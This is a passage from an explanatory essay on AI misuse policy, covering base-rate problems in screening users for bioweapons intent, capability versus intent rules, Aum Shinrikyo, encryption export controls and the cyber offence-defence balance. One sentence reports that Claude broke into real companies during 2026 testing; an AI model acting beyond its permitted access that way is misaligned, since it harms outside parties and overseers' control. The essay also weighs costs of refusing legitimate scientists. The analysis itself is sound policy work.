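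Zilinskas also gives a different picture of the secret laboratories. He and Leitenberg interviewed scientists who had worked in them, all of whom had attended briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB told them that the Soviet Union had to develop biological weapons because the United States was doing so, although the United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. The statement that "most of them did not know" may therefore be too simple, since these scientists had been told that the work was offensive. An AI company still faces the same difficulty, because a sincere researcher may have no idea of the work's purpose or may believe that the weapon is necessary for defence.

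The research itself may not reveal the user's intent either. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, titled with his Soviet-era name, Alibek spoke of "dark zones", where a result could serve defence or attack and an outsider can't tell the purpose from the work. If a ministry directs an unwitting scientist to use a model for weapons research, the ministry's intent makes it deliberate misuse, much as a criminal's intent does when they hijack somebody else's AI agent. But the conversation may show only the scientist's intent, because the ministry takes no part in it.

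### Why an accurate screen flags mostly innocent people

Any attempt to pick out malicious users automatically also has to cope with how rare they are. The following numbers are illustrative.

A hypothetical AI company has 10 million users, 10 of whom are malicious. It builds a screen that catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The screen will catch all or nearly all of the 10, but it will also flag about 100,000 innocent users, so roughly one flagged user in 10,000 is malicious.

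The screen is still useful. A randomly chosen user has a one in a million chance of being malicious, and a flagged user's chance is about a hundred times that. But spending one hour on each flagged person would take about 55 investigators a full year, and nearly everyone they examined would be innocent.

Reducing false alarms would raise the proportion of flagged users who are malicious, while catching the last 1% of attackers would hardly change that proportion. If the screen wrongly flagged one innocent user in 10,000, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and one flagged user in 100 would be malicious. For half of the flagged users to be malicious, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. A screen applied to ambiguous scientific questions is unlikely to come close to that rate.

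The real number of malicious users is unknown. Even if there were 100 rather than 10, only about one in 1,000 flagged users would be malicious. Looking only at a suspicious group raises the proportion, but perhaps not by enough. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, although the company didn't say how many.

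### Blocking useful science or missing an attacker

A company that can't tell the two groups apart has to decide which mistake it would rather make. Volz reports that Anthropic erred on the side of caution, because missing malicious activity could have severe consequences.

A rough calculation shows when this is right. Blocking a flagged user is worthwhile if:

chance the user is malicious × chance that blocking prevents the harm × cost of the harm > cost of blocking an innocent user

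If the chance is one in 10,000, as in the example, and blocking an innocent user costs $1,000 in lost work, blocking would be worthwhile for any harm above $10 million, provided it always prevented the harm. If it worked only one time in ten, the threshold would be $100 million. Blocking might fail because the attacker switched to another model, as the chikungunya platform did, or be unnecessary because the attacker would have failed anyway, like most novices in the Active Site trial.

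A pandemic would cost far more than either amount, so caution about the most dangerous biology is reasonable even if nearly everyone it affects is innocent. The same caution would be excessive for requests that might help someone vandalise a website, so a company shouldn't use one level of suspicion for every kind of request.

The $1,000 figure may be much too low for the people who matter most. A biology filter will repeatedly flag virologists and toxicologists, including those who develop vaccines and antidotes, but not lawyers or novelists. Botulinum toxin, once a candidate weapon, is now used to treat migraine. If a filter had delayed that work, patients would have gone without treatment and never known why. A company will therefore tend to hear less about this kind of mistake than about an attack.

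Short of a ban, the company can also refuse a single answer or limit a user to weaker models, as happened to the bird flu researcher. These steps do less harm to an innocent scientist, so they need less evidence. A chance of one in 10,000 may justify refusing a question about a pandemic virus, but it falls far short of justifying a public accusation. Anthropic withheld identifying details from its biology cases partly because naming the scientists or their laboratories could have exposed them to harm.

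### The objection that context carries information

The base-rate example uses a single screen, but a real investigator can look at much more. Koblentz told Gounder that he would consider a researcher's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Each of these can change the odds considerably.

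Suppose that all the malicious users on the list of 100,000 have unexplained funding, but only one innocent user in 20 does. Checking the funding leaves about 5,000 innocent people on the list. A second clue that is equally good and unrelated to the first leaves about 250. About one person in 26 on the remaining list is then malicious, and a small team could investigate everyone on it.

The objection succeeds in this example, but the example's assumptions favor it. Clues are rarely independent. State funding, a military site and secrecy tend to occur together, so a second clue adds much less than the first. No one knows the true percentages either, because measuring them would require a sizeable group of confirmed weapons scientists who had used AI, and no such group is publicly known.

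Context from outside the conversation can be even better evidence of intent. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, Leitenberg discusses a 1993 list by American military intelligence that compared weapons facilities with legitimate ones on 40 characteristics, such as security and the treatment of waste. He thought the list distinguished them reasonably well. An AI company sees none of this, but a government might. Conversely, Anthropic says researchers inadvertently disclose to its models secrets that governments lack. An investigator would probably learn more from both kinds of evidence than from either alone.

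The objection is weakest where the judgement depends on a country's reputation. Leitenberg concluded in 1970 that observers could perhaps tell offensive research from defensive research, but that their answer depended largely on what they already knew or suspected about the national programme. He admitted that this was circular. If investigators assume that a government wants biological weapons, all of its virology looks like evidence that it does.

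Leitenberg gives a later example from 2002, when American officials accused Cuba of limited offensive research. Secretary of State Colin Powell qualified the charge by saying that Cuba had the "capacity and capability" to conduct such research. Leitenberg replied that capacity and capability do not show whether a country has an offensive programme, and that by this standard the charge would very likely apply to every country in Europe.

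Context can therefore clear many innocent people and help investigators decide whom to examine first, but it is much less useful for establishing what a skilled scientist in a state institution is working towards. Anthropic concludes from its cases that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through trusted access, which relies on checks of the user and the institution. Such checks should stop anonymous novices and make it harder for resellers to return within days of a ban. They would probably have excluded Pasechnik too, but only because he worked in the Soviet Union, since his scientific record was excellent and his laboratory was officially developing vaccines.

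## Whether rules should turn on capability or on intent

Checks on users fail when nobody can discover a user's purpose, as in Pasechnik's laboratory. A legislator who doesn't want to guess at purposes can regulate capability instead. A capability rule restricts any model that can do something dangerous, whoever uses it, whereas an intent rule lets anyone use the model and acts only against people who mean to do harm with it. Many real laws mix the two, but what each contributes is easier to see in its pure form.

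### The case for capability

The argument for basing rules on capability starts from the fact that intent is hidden and can change. Even a perfect check reveals only what somebody wants that day. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists only one successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen, the anthrax letters of 2001. Investigators concluded that the attacker was an American biodefence researcher, whom his employer had already decided to trust, and that he had stolen the bacteria from his own laboratory. The problem is worse with an open-weight model because the developer can't take it back from a user who later turns violent.

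If enough people are able to cause a disaster, one of them will probably want to. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, and the threat of prison would deter many of the rest. But some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He thinks it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million. In the real world a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so hardly anyone in the group can build one. Bostrom worries that some future technology will give many more of them the means to cause a disaster.

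AI could increase the number of people who have both the skill and the wish to kill, two things that have rarely coincided. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) takes this idea from a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned that new technologies would let individuals cause mass destruction without large facilities or rare materials. Amodei adds that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. A person who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner may want to kill but lacks the skill and discipline. A powerful model could give a virologist's skill to the loner, who has less to lose.

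An obvious objection is that many known terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei replies that if an attack demands great skill, the people who succeed at it will be skilled, even if nearly all skilled people are peaceful. School shootings require little skill, so the people who commit them are a better guide to what would happen if mass killing became easy. His reply is logically sound, but it only shows that skill and peacefulness could be correlated, and he doesn't measure whether they are. The loner with a virologist's skill also remains a forecast, since the models in the Active Site trial did not bring novices anywhere near that level.

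Dangerous capabilities also cause accidents. Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons but got 15, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Claude broke into real companies during its tests in 2026. A rule based on intent doesn't apply to either case, because nobody intended the harm. However, a ban on releasing the model to the public wouldn't have prevented the Claude incidents, which happened in testing. The risk of accidents is a reason to handle a capability carefully, but only sometimes a reason to withhold it.

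### How the number of capable people changes the odds

A simple formula shows how the second and third steps work together. Suppose N people are able to carry out an attack, and each has a probability p of attempting it in a given year. The chance that one particular person does nothing is 1 − p. If they all decide independently, the chance that nobody does anything is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one attempt is:

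P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Yearly probability for each person (p) | People who are able (N) | Chance of at least one attempt a year (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | About 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000,000 | About 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1,000,000 | About 1% |

P is the chance that somebody attempts an attack in a given year, and many attempts fail. People are equally peaceful in the first two rows, but an attempt goes from a remote possibility to likely when the capability spreads from a thousand specialists to a million people. The third row shows that intent still matters. If people are a hundred times less inclined to attack, P falls from 63% to 1%, although 1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade.

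The result depends almost entirely on the product of N and p, so halving either one reduces the 63% to about 39%, and the formula alone gives no reason to target capability rather than intent. The case for acting on capability is that a new technology can multiply N by a thousand, and a restriction can prevent this, while no known policy could make people a thousand times more peaceful.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows whether a future technology would let one attacker devastate civilisation or would take hundreds, and in most cases half the residual would still be enough. The formula gives a similar result if the expected number of attempts a year (N × p) is just as uncertain. Suppose it could be anything from a thousandth to a thousand, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The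 average chance of at least one attempt is then about 54%, and halving p reduces it only to about 49%, because over most of that range an attempt is either very unlikely or almost certain. Halving N has the same effect. A capability rule that only makes a dangerous tool somewhat harder to get would therefore also reduce the risk very little, so the rule has to keep the number of capable people very small.

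The independence assumption is unrealistic in at least two ways. First, people act in groups. If the million people in the second row belonged to groups of ten that always act together, there would be only 100,000 separate decisions, and the chance of an attempt would fall from 63% to about 10%. Second, people copy one another. Amodei notes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common later, without any change in technology to explain it. Copying makes attacks cluster, so there may be more years without an attack than the formula predicts, followed by worse years.

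The result holds even if p differs from person to person, as long as p is the average. But if Amodei is right about skill and motive, that average will rise as N grows, because the newcomers will be more dangerous than the experts who could already attack.

### The case for intent

The same numbers can also be used to estimate the cost of a capability rule. In the second row, taking a tool away from a million people stops an average of one would-be attacker a year. If each person loses $1,000 worth of work, that is $1 billion for each attacker stopped. In the third row, it is $100 billion. Preventing a pandemic might be worth either sum, but preventing most other crimes would not. These figures also hold only if the attacker can't get the tool somewhere else.

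Attacks are also much rarer than the means to commit them. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that bioterrorism makes up 0.02% of terrorist attacks. Amodei considers this gap between what people could do and what they choose to do the best objection to his own view. A pathogen may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent men, most of whom lack the patience for months of careful work. Amodei would bet against an attack happening immediately after one became widely possible. But he calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and a single exception could kill millions.

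A record of no attempts at an attack is good evidence that the specialists who could already carry it out are safe to leave alone, but poor evidence about what would happen if many more people could. Suppose 100,000 people could have carried out a certain attack in each of the last 20 years and none of them tried. That record would show, with 95% confidence, only that each person's chance of trying in a given year is below about 1.5 in a million. If a new tool then gave the same ability to a million people, ten times as many, a chance of 1.5 in a million each would mean a 78% chance of at least one attempt in any given year.

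The remaining argument for intent is about fairness, because capability rules restrict people who have done no harm. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, develop it in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe three marks of an "extraordinary" government intervention:

1. It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that someone expects, before there is clear evidence that the harm will happen. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive measure would work.
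2. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can count as extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every such intervention. They place voluntary testing before release low on this scale and call American export controls on AI chips modest.

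Their main fear is that controls on AI would escalate. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, but it was partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. They see no such bottleneck for AI, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. A government determined to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, such as licences for new models and limits on open-weight ones. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where the restrictions would stop, and would rather invest in resilience.

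That demand is reasonable, and the marks help to answer it. A law that a legislature passes after ordinary debate lacks the third mark, even if it restricts models before any disaster. The second mark fits some AI companies better than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers carries out each task the user requests, so it bears more responsibility than a shop that sells a crowbar and has no part in what the buyer does next. The developer of an open-weight model is closer to the shop.

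Intent rules can burden innocent people too, because stopping an attacker before the attack requires the police to watch people who have not yet done anything. Bostrom considers an extreme case, in which a technology of mass destruction is easy to use and already everywhere. Capability rules would then come too late, and states might have to monitor everybody closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. He imagines citizens wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to a computer for analysis. He leaves open whether such a technology of mass destruction will ever exist. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is moving in that direction and warns against relying too much on government to prevent it. Still, anyone who dislikes surveillance has a reason to prefer some early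 limits on capability.

### Aum Shinrikyo as a test of both arguments

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult also ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any known non-state group.

Aum Shinrikyo's history supports the claim that intent can change. In the mid-1980s, an inspector would have found a yoga studio. The violence began after a follower drowned by accident in 1988 and the leader, Shoko Asahara, had the body burned in secret. Members then killed one of the dead man's friends, who wanted to leave the cult, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on parliamentary elections and won almost no votes. Bleek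 thinks this defeat pushed it from planning to survive an apocalypse towards trying to start one.

The cult complicates Amodei's claim that skill and the wish to kill rarely coincide. According to Times Higher Education's *A graphic warning from Japan* (2005), the five main subway attackers had all graduated in science from some of Japan's most prestigious universities. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral work in virology. One such group is compatible with the claim that the combination is rare. But good careers and education did not restrain these men, so a rule that trusted people because of their qualifications would have trusted them.

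The Aum cult's lack of capability protected Tokyo from its biological attacks. The cult had the intent, the money and some relevant training, yet it failed in ten separate attempts to spread biological agents in a city. Bleek attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. This lends some support to a rule based on capability, because an AI model that spots errors might have helped the cult correct its mistakes. But Bleek also thinks the cult faced several further obstacles, so nobody can know whether that help would have been enough.

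The chemical attacks are better evidence for acting on intent, because the police had good reason to suspect Aum months before the subway attack. In June 1994 the cult killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, the senior official who oversaw the investigation, describes what the police then learned. By August they knew that one of the casualties was a judge hearing a case about Aum, that an affiliate of the cult had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin, and that an Aum newsletter had mentioned sarin before the attack. On 16 November a police laboratory found sarin residue in soil taken from near an Aum site.

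Police had scheduled the raid for 22 March 1995, two days after the subway attack. Only three regional police forces had jurisdiction, officials worried about their officers' safety, and the police needed protective clothing from the military. The local police had also lost time investigating an innocent resident of Matsumoto who kept chemicals at home for photography and pottery. Nobody could have made sarin from those chemicals, so the error was partly a misjudgement of capability.

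Knowing the cult's intent was therefore useless without somebody able to act on it. *Aum Shinrikyo and the Japanese Law on Bioterrorism* (Sugishima, 2003) found that nobody had prosecuted the perpetrators for their failed biological attacks, which exposed gaps in the law on biological weapons. An intent rule has to cover preparation and failed attempts, or it takes effect only after people have died. In a study of the cult published by the think tank CNAS (2011), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and colleagues compare dealing with such groups to Russian roulette, since most chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

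The police's strongest clue was the combination of a newsletter that mentioned sarin and soil that contained it. Very few organizations both publish violent fantasies and buy dangerous chemicals, though many do one or the other.

### What earlier laws did

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, bans disease agents and toxins according to their purpose. The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the ban on possession covers only types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a small stock of an agent that would be illegal in a weapons plant. Because the convention doesn't depend on a list, it also covers agents that nobody had discovered in 1972. Its weakness is that a state can hide its purpose, as the Soviet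 Union did behind Biopreparat's civilian work.

American law on bomb instructions began closer to a capability rule and became an intent rule. After the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed restricting such instructions on the internet. Her first draft would have punished anyone who distributed information they had reason to know could be used to make a bomb (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Senate passes bill restricting speech on bomb-making*, 1995). A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union said this would have made newspapers liable for describing the Oklahoma City bomb. That June, the Senate narrowed the bill to cover only people who intended or knew that the information would be used for a crime.

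Even the narrower version took four more years to become law. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes how negotiators from the two houses of Congress replaced that version with a study by the Justice Department. The department reported in 1997 that detailed instructions were already easy to find in books and online, and that the constitutional right to free speech would prevent an indiscriminate ban. Congress passed the law in 1999. It applies to a person who teaches or distributes such information and either intends it to be used in a federal crime of violence or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

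The law also covers information about biological and chemical weapons. It would probably reach somebody who used a chatbot to write instructions for a friend's planned attack. It would be much harder to apply to an AI company that knows only that some unidentified user among millions may be dangerous. Sceptics told the Los Angeles Times, in *Bill Takes Aim at Bomb Instructions on Net*, that intent would be difficult to prove and that most bomb-making material online would remain legal. These limits follow from requiring intent, which also keeps the law from applying to newspapers and chemistry teachers.

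Export controls combine the two approaches. A government lists sensitive goods by what they can do, then decides whether to allow a sale by looking at the buyer, the destination and the intended use. The list means officials don't have to investigate every sale, and the checks let honest customers buy listed goods. Buyers who want to evade the checks usually use front companies. According to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, police traced the purchase of Aum's raw materials to a front company within a month of the Matsumoto attack. Officials who checked only the paperwork might well have approved that purchase.

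A list can also cover too much. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, because criminals and hostile states could use it. The controls were in effect a capability threshold, because they limited the length of the key that unlocks a message, and longer keys are harder to break. Officials also proposed a guaranteed way for the government to read private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software.

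Industry and privacy groups lobbied against the controls, and federal courts disagreed about whether software code counted as protected speech. In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would allow keys of any length, with some exceptions, and new rules followed in January 2000, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* records. The new rules still required a technical review and treated foreign governments and countries under sanctions differently from ordinary customers. The government kept the combined approach but relied much less on capability.

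Kapoor and Narayanan use this history as a warning, because encryption went on to secure online shopping and banking. The warning applies well to AI tools that find software flaws, which defenders also need, but less well to help with a pandemic virus. Encryption mostly protects its users, and criminals' access to it did limited harm, while a single pandemic could do more harm than the loss of decades of research. The encryption case is a good argument against setting a threshold wherever a capability might help a criminal, but a weaker one against setting any threshold at all.

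### One model under three rules

In a hypothetical case, a company has built a model that can guide a person through difficult laboratory work with viruses, and 100,000 people want this help. Ten of them are planning an attack. Eight are novices acting alone, and two are trained scientists at a cult's front company. The other 99,990 have legitimate purposes, but 20,000 of them, including students, independent researchers and scientists in poor countries, have no recognised institution behind them.

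Under the capability rule, the company may not offer the ability to anyone outside its staff. Under the intent rule, it must serve everyone unless it has evidence of a harmful purpose, and the police prosecute people who plan attacks. Three of the novices reveal their plans to the model, so the company refuses to help and reports them. Under the combined rule, the same criminal law applies and everyone may use the model for other work, but only people who pass a check of their identity, employer and project may use it for virus work.

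| Rule | Legitimate users refused | Attackers refused | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 99,990 | 10 | It stops vaccine research along with the attacks |
| Intent | None | 3 | Seven attackers have expert help until somebody discovers their plans |
| Combined | 20,000 | 8 | It refuses competent outsiders and admits the two most skilled attackers |

The combined rule refuses 2,500 legitimate users for every attacker it stops. The capability rule would stop the last two attackers too, but it would refuse another 79,990 people, or almost 40,000 for each. Whether this is worth it depends on how much the model would help those two attackers, who are trained scientists. Refusing them achieves little if they could do the work anyway, but if they could cause a pandemic only with the model's help, the capability rule might be right even with that many more refusals. The Active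 Site trial tested only novices, so it doesn't show how much a model would help trained scientists.

The combined rule has two other faults that the table doesn't show. A careless scientist with a good employer and an honest project will pass the check but may still cause an accident, so the check would have to cover laboratory safety as well as purpose. Someone who was harmless when the company approved them may also be dangerous a year later, so the company would have to repeat its checks and keep monitoring how people use the model.

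The combined rule is still the best of the three for abilities that could kill on a very large scale. Capability decides which functions need protection, so investigators don't have to judge the motives of everyone who uses the model. The check of purpose then applies to a much smaller group, where it is more likely to work. Bostrom similarly argues that changing people's motives is nearly hopeless as a defence once anybody can use a new biological technology, but that closer screening of applicants could meaningfully reduce the risk while only the staff of certain laboratories can use it. For lesser harms, such as vandalising websites, the intent rule is usually enough, because the damage is limited and the police can act afterwards.

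The combined rule works only while somebody controls access. If another developer publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, the eight novices can use it without passing a check, and so can the 20,000 legitimate outsiders who previously had to go without. A legislator could try to restrict that model too, but that would protect the public only while every capable developer complied. If one stopped complying, only the intent rule would remain, and the police would have to find the ten attackers themselves.

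## Whether defence can keep pace with attack

Even when the police can't find every attacker in time, a society can make attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive. How well this works depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. For AI, the balance varies with the type of attack. The same model might help a software company repair flaws faster than criminals can exploit them, but also help somebody develop a pathogen faster than anyone can vaccinate against it.

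### The case for optimism

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, and in cybersecurity they can usually spend more on them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a projection of $213 billion in cyberdefence spending for 2025.

Defenders also know their own systems. A company can give a model its source code and network records and let it search them for weeks without hiding. An intruder must either run AI on the victim's machines, using whatever computing power is available there, or exchange data with a distant server, and both may set off an alarm. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, therefore expects that defenders will often be able to run more capable AI systems than their attackers.

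An AI developer can also give defenders a new model before anyone else gets it. The defenders' fixes then protect everyone who installs them, while a flaw an attacker finds is useful only until someone fixes it.

The best-known proponents of this view are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the balance in their favour, because defenders can find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers find them.

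Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute supports this with a precedent. Automated bug-finding tools have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until one makes it fail. Anyone, including criminals, could download these tools, but they became mainly defensive because the security industry paid for them and software makers had fuller access to the code.

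The precedent is encouraging, but AI models differ from fuzzers in two ways. A fuzzer only finds faults, and a person must carry out the rest of the attack, whereas the best models have completed whole intrusions on AISI's cyber ranges. Companies also had years to adopt fuzzers, while language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

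### Resilience or non-proliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest mainly in resilience, society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them, whatever tools the attackers use. They contrast this with non-proliferation, the attempt to restrict powerful AI to a few actors.

Their main objection to non-proliferation is that it depends on a single barrier. If someone steals a model's files, or a technical breakthrough makes training much cheaper, the barrier fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it has no other protection ready. Resilience spreads protection over many places.

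They also think an AI model is a poor place to stop misuse, because the requests it receives rarely reveal the whole plan. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords. An email filter, a browser that blocks malicious sites and a login that requires a second proof of identity work without information about the sender's purpose, and they also work against a fraudster who uses no AI. If developers trained their models to refuse all work on security flaws, defenders would lose a tool that determined attackers could still get by training their own models.

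Kapoor and Narayanan propose funding AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. They also propose rewarding people who report flaws in other organisations' software, as technology companies already do for their own. In biology, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps.

The later essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI is unlike earlier technologies because its abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan, who call AI a "normal technology", concede some of this. They recall that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a time, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They expect that the AI transition won't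 be smooth by default either.

Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have done little about resilience. Restricting AI developers takes one decision that affects a few companies, but resilience takes money and work from thousands of hospitals, councils and utilities. This is a serious weakness if capable models are about to spread. Resilience is still a reasonable policy, but defenders need time, and a restriction can provide some. They partly accept this, since they think testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare. A delay of a few months helps only if defenders use it, and how much they can do depends on how quickly they can repair their systems.

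### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

To close a security flaw, somebody has to find it, write and test a fix, distribute the fix, and get users to install it. AI speeds up the search for flaws the most, because a model can read code day and night. It can also draft fixes. Installation is slower to change, because a hospital may have to switch off a machine that patients need, or first check that the update won't break other software. Lohn observes that installing fixes has historically taken much longer than making them, and concludes that AI could do more good by speeding up the testing of updates than their development.

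Suppose an attacker and a defender start looking for the same flaw on the same day. The attacker needs 100 days to find and exploit it. The defender needs 60 days to find it and 30 to install a fix, and so finishes 10 days before the attack. If AI makes finding and exploiting flaws ten times faster, but installing the fix still takes 30 days, the attacker needs 10 days and the defender needs 36. The defender is then exposed for 26 days.

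| How much faster both sides work, except at installation | Attacker ready after | Defender safe after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 days | 90 days | Safe by 10 days |
| One third faster | 75 days | 75 days | Level |
| Twice as fast | 50 days | 60 days | Exposed for 10 days |
| Ten times as fast | 10 days | 36 days | Exposed for 26 days |
| A hundred times as fast | 1 day | About 31 days | Exposed for almost 30 days |

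If both sides become *k* times faster, the exposure in days is 30 − 40/*k*. A speedup of one third is enough to remove the defender's lead, and most of the increase in exposure comes early. Beyond a tenfold speedup, even a much better model adds only a few more days of exposure, because the defender is then waiting almost entirely for installation.

The defender could respond by cutting the time taken to install fixes from 30 days to 4, or by starting 26 days before the attacker. Early access to a model provides such a head start, but it helps only once for each flaw, and only if the defender uses the time to install fixes as well as find flaws.

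The example is unfair to defenders in one respect, because it assumes that AI speeds up everything the attacker does. Lohn points out that attackers need infrastructure, such as disguised servers and accounts, which may take time to build. If 20 of the attacker's 100 days went on this work and AI didn't shorten it, a tenfold speedup in finding would cut the attacker's total to 28 days, and the defender would be exposed for 8 days instead of 26.

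It is too favourable to defenders in another way. When a fix is released, attackers learn that the flaw exists, and the more capable their models, the sooner they can exploit it on machines that lack the update. The software industry usually allows for this by delaying publication of the details. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), people who find flaws publish the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix appears if that is sooner. Those periods were set when finding a flaw took experts a long time.

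### Why the amount of effort matters

The example follows a single flaw, but large programs contain many, and attackers and defenders will find different ones. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when attackers and defenders both put in more effort.

The function F(A, D) gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. The balance between them can be measured by dividing the defender's investment by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success. Suppose a defender spends $1 million and an attacker needs $3 million to reach that level. The ratio is one third. If the defender then spends $2 million and the attacker needs $10 million, the ratio falls to one fifth, so the higher spending has favoured defence. Many definitions of the balance have assumed that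 the ratio is the same at every level of spending.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the change with a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border does little good, because invaders can go round it, but one twice as long may stop the invasion. France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts, failed against Germany in 1940 partly because it did not extend along the Belgian border.

"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" finds the same pattern, which it calls offensive-then-defensive scaling, in models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use flaws the defender has not found. When both sides invest little, further investment by both helps the attacker, who can exploit the gaps the defender has left. When both already invest heavily, it helps the defender, who has begun to cover every gap. The paper argues that the pattern may also apply to defence against drone swarms, but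 probably not to missile defence.

A simplified version for software can also account for installation. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender independently find the same share of them. The attacker can use any flaw it has found that the defender has not closed.

| Share of the flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender installs every fix | Usable flaws if the defender installs half the fixes |
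|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | About 10 |
| 50% | 25 | About 38 |
| 90% | 9 | About 50 |
| 99% | 1 | About 50 |

The middle column shows the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, in which the danger grows at first and then shrinks. Better AI would help this defender in the long run. In the last column the danger grows and never shrinks, because the defender leaves half the flaws it knows about unfixed. In this model, more searching never helps a defender who installs half or fewer of the fixes.

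If the two sides use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the assumption that they search independently is doubtful. This overlap helps a defender who installs every fix much more than one who installs only half. The assumption that the number of flaws is fixed is also unrealistic, because companies keep adding code and some of their fixes introduce new flaws. A defender may therefore never reach the bottom of the table.

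### Forty-four effects in different directions

Lohn declines to give a single answer because the balance between attack and defence depends on many things besides the number of flaws. He collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 claims about its character, then considered how better AI would affect each. He arrived at 44 expected effects, which point in different directions.

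AI will write more code, which gives defenders more to protect, but it can also rewrite old, insecure code that nobody has time to fix. AI agents can replace employees who might fall for fraudulent emails, but intruders can manipulate those agents. AI can investigate far more alerts than a human team, so defenders can make their alarms more sensitive. If a few AI systems write most of the world's software, the same mistake may appear everywhere, although developers can instruct the systems to vary their approach.

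Speed doesn't always help the attacker either. The network limits how fast large amounts of data can be copied, and a defender can deliberately add delays, for example by requiring a person to approve the deletion of important files. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, concludes in its summary of the study that such delays could let defenders gain more from AI than attackers do if the defenders keep up with new discoveries, but it calls this advantage "far from guaranteed".

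Lohn calls his assessments preliminary. Counting the effects also can't show which side wins, because one large effect may outweigh twenty small ones. The list is more useful for finding the effects that policy can change. For example, a government can help hospitals install updates, although nobody can prevent attackers from choosing their targets.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best controlled evidence on finding and fixing software flaws comes from a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. The seven finalists' systems searched real open-source software and wrote repairs without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, so they knew how many there were.

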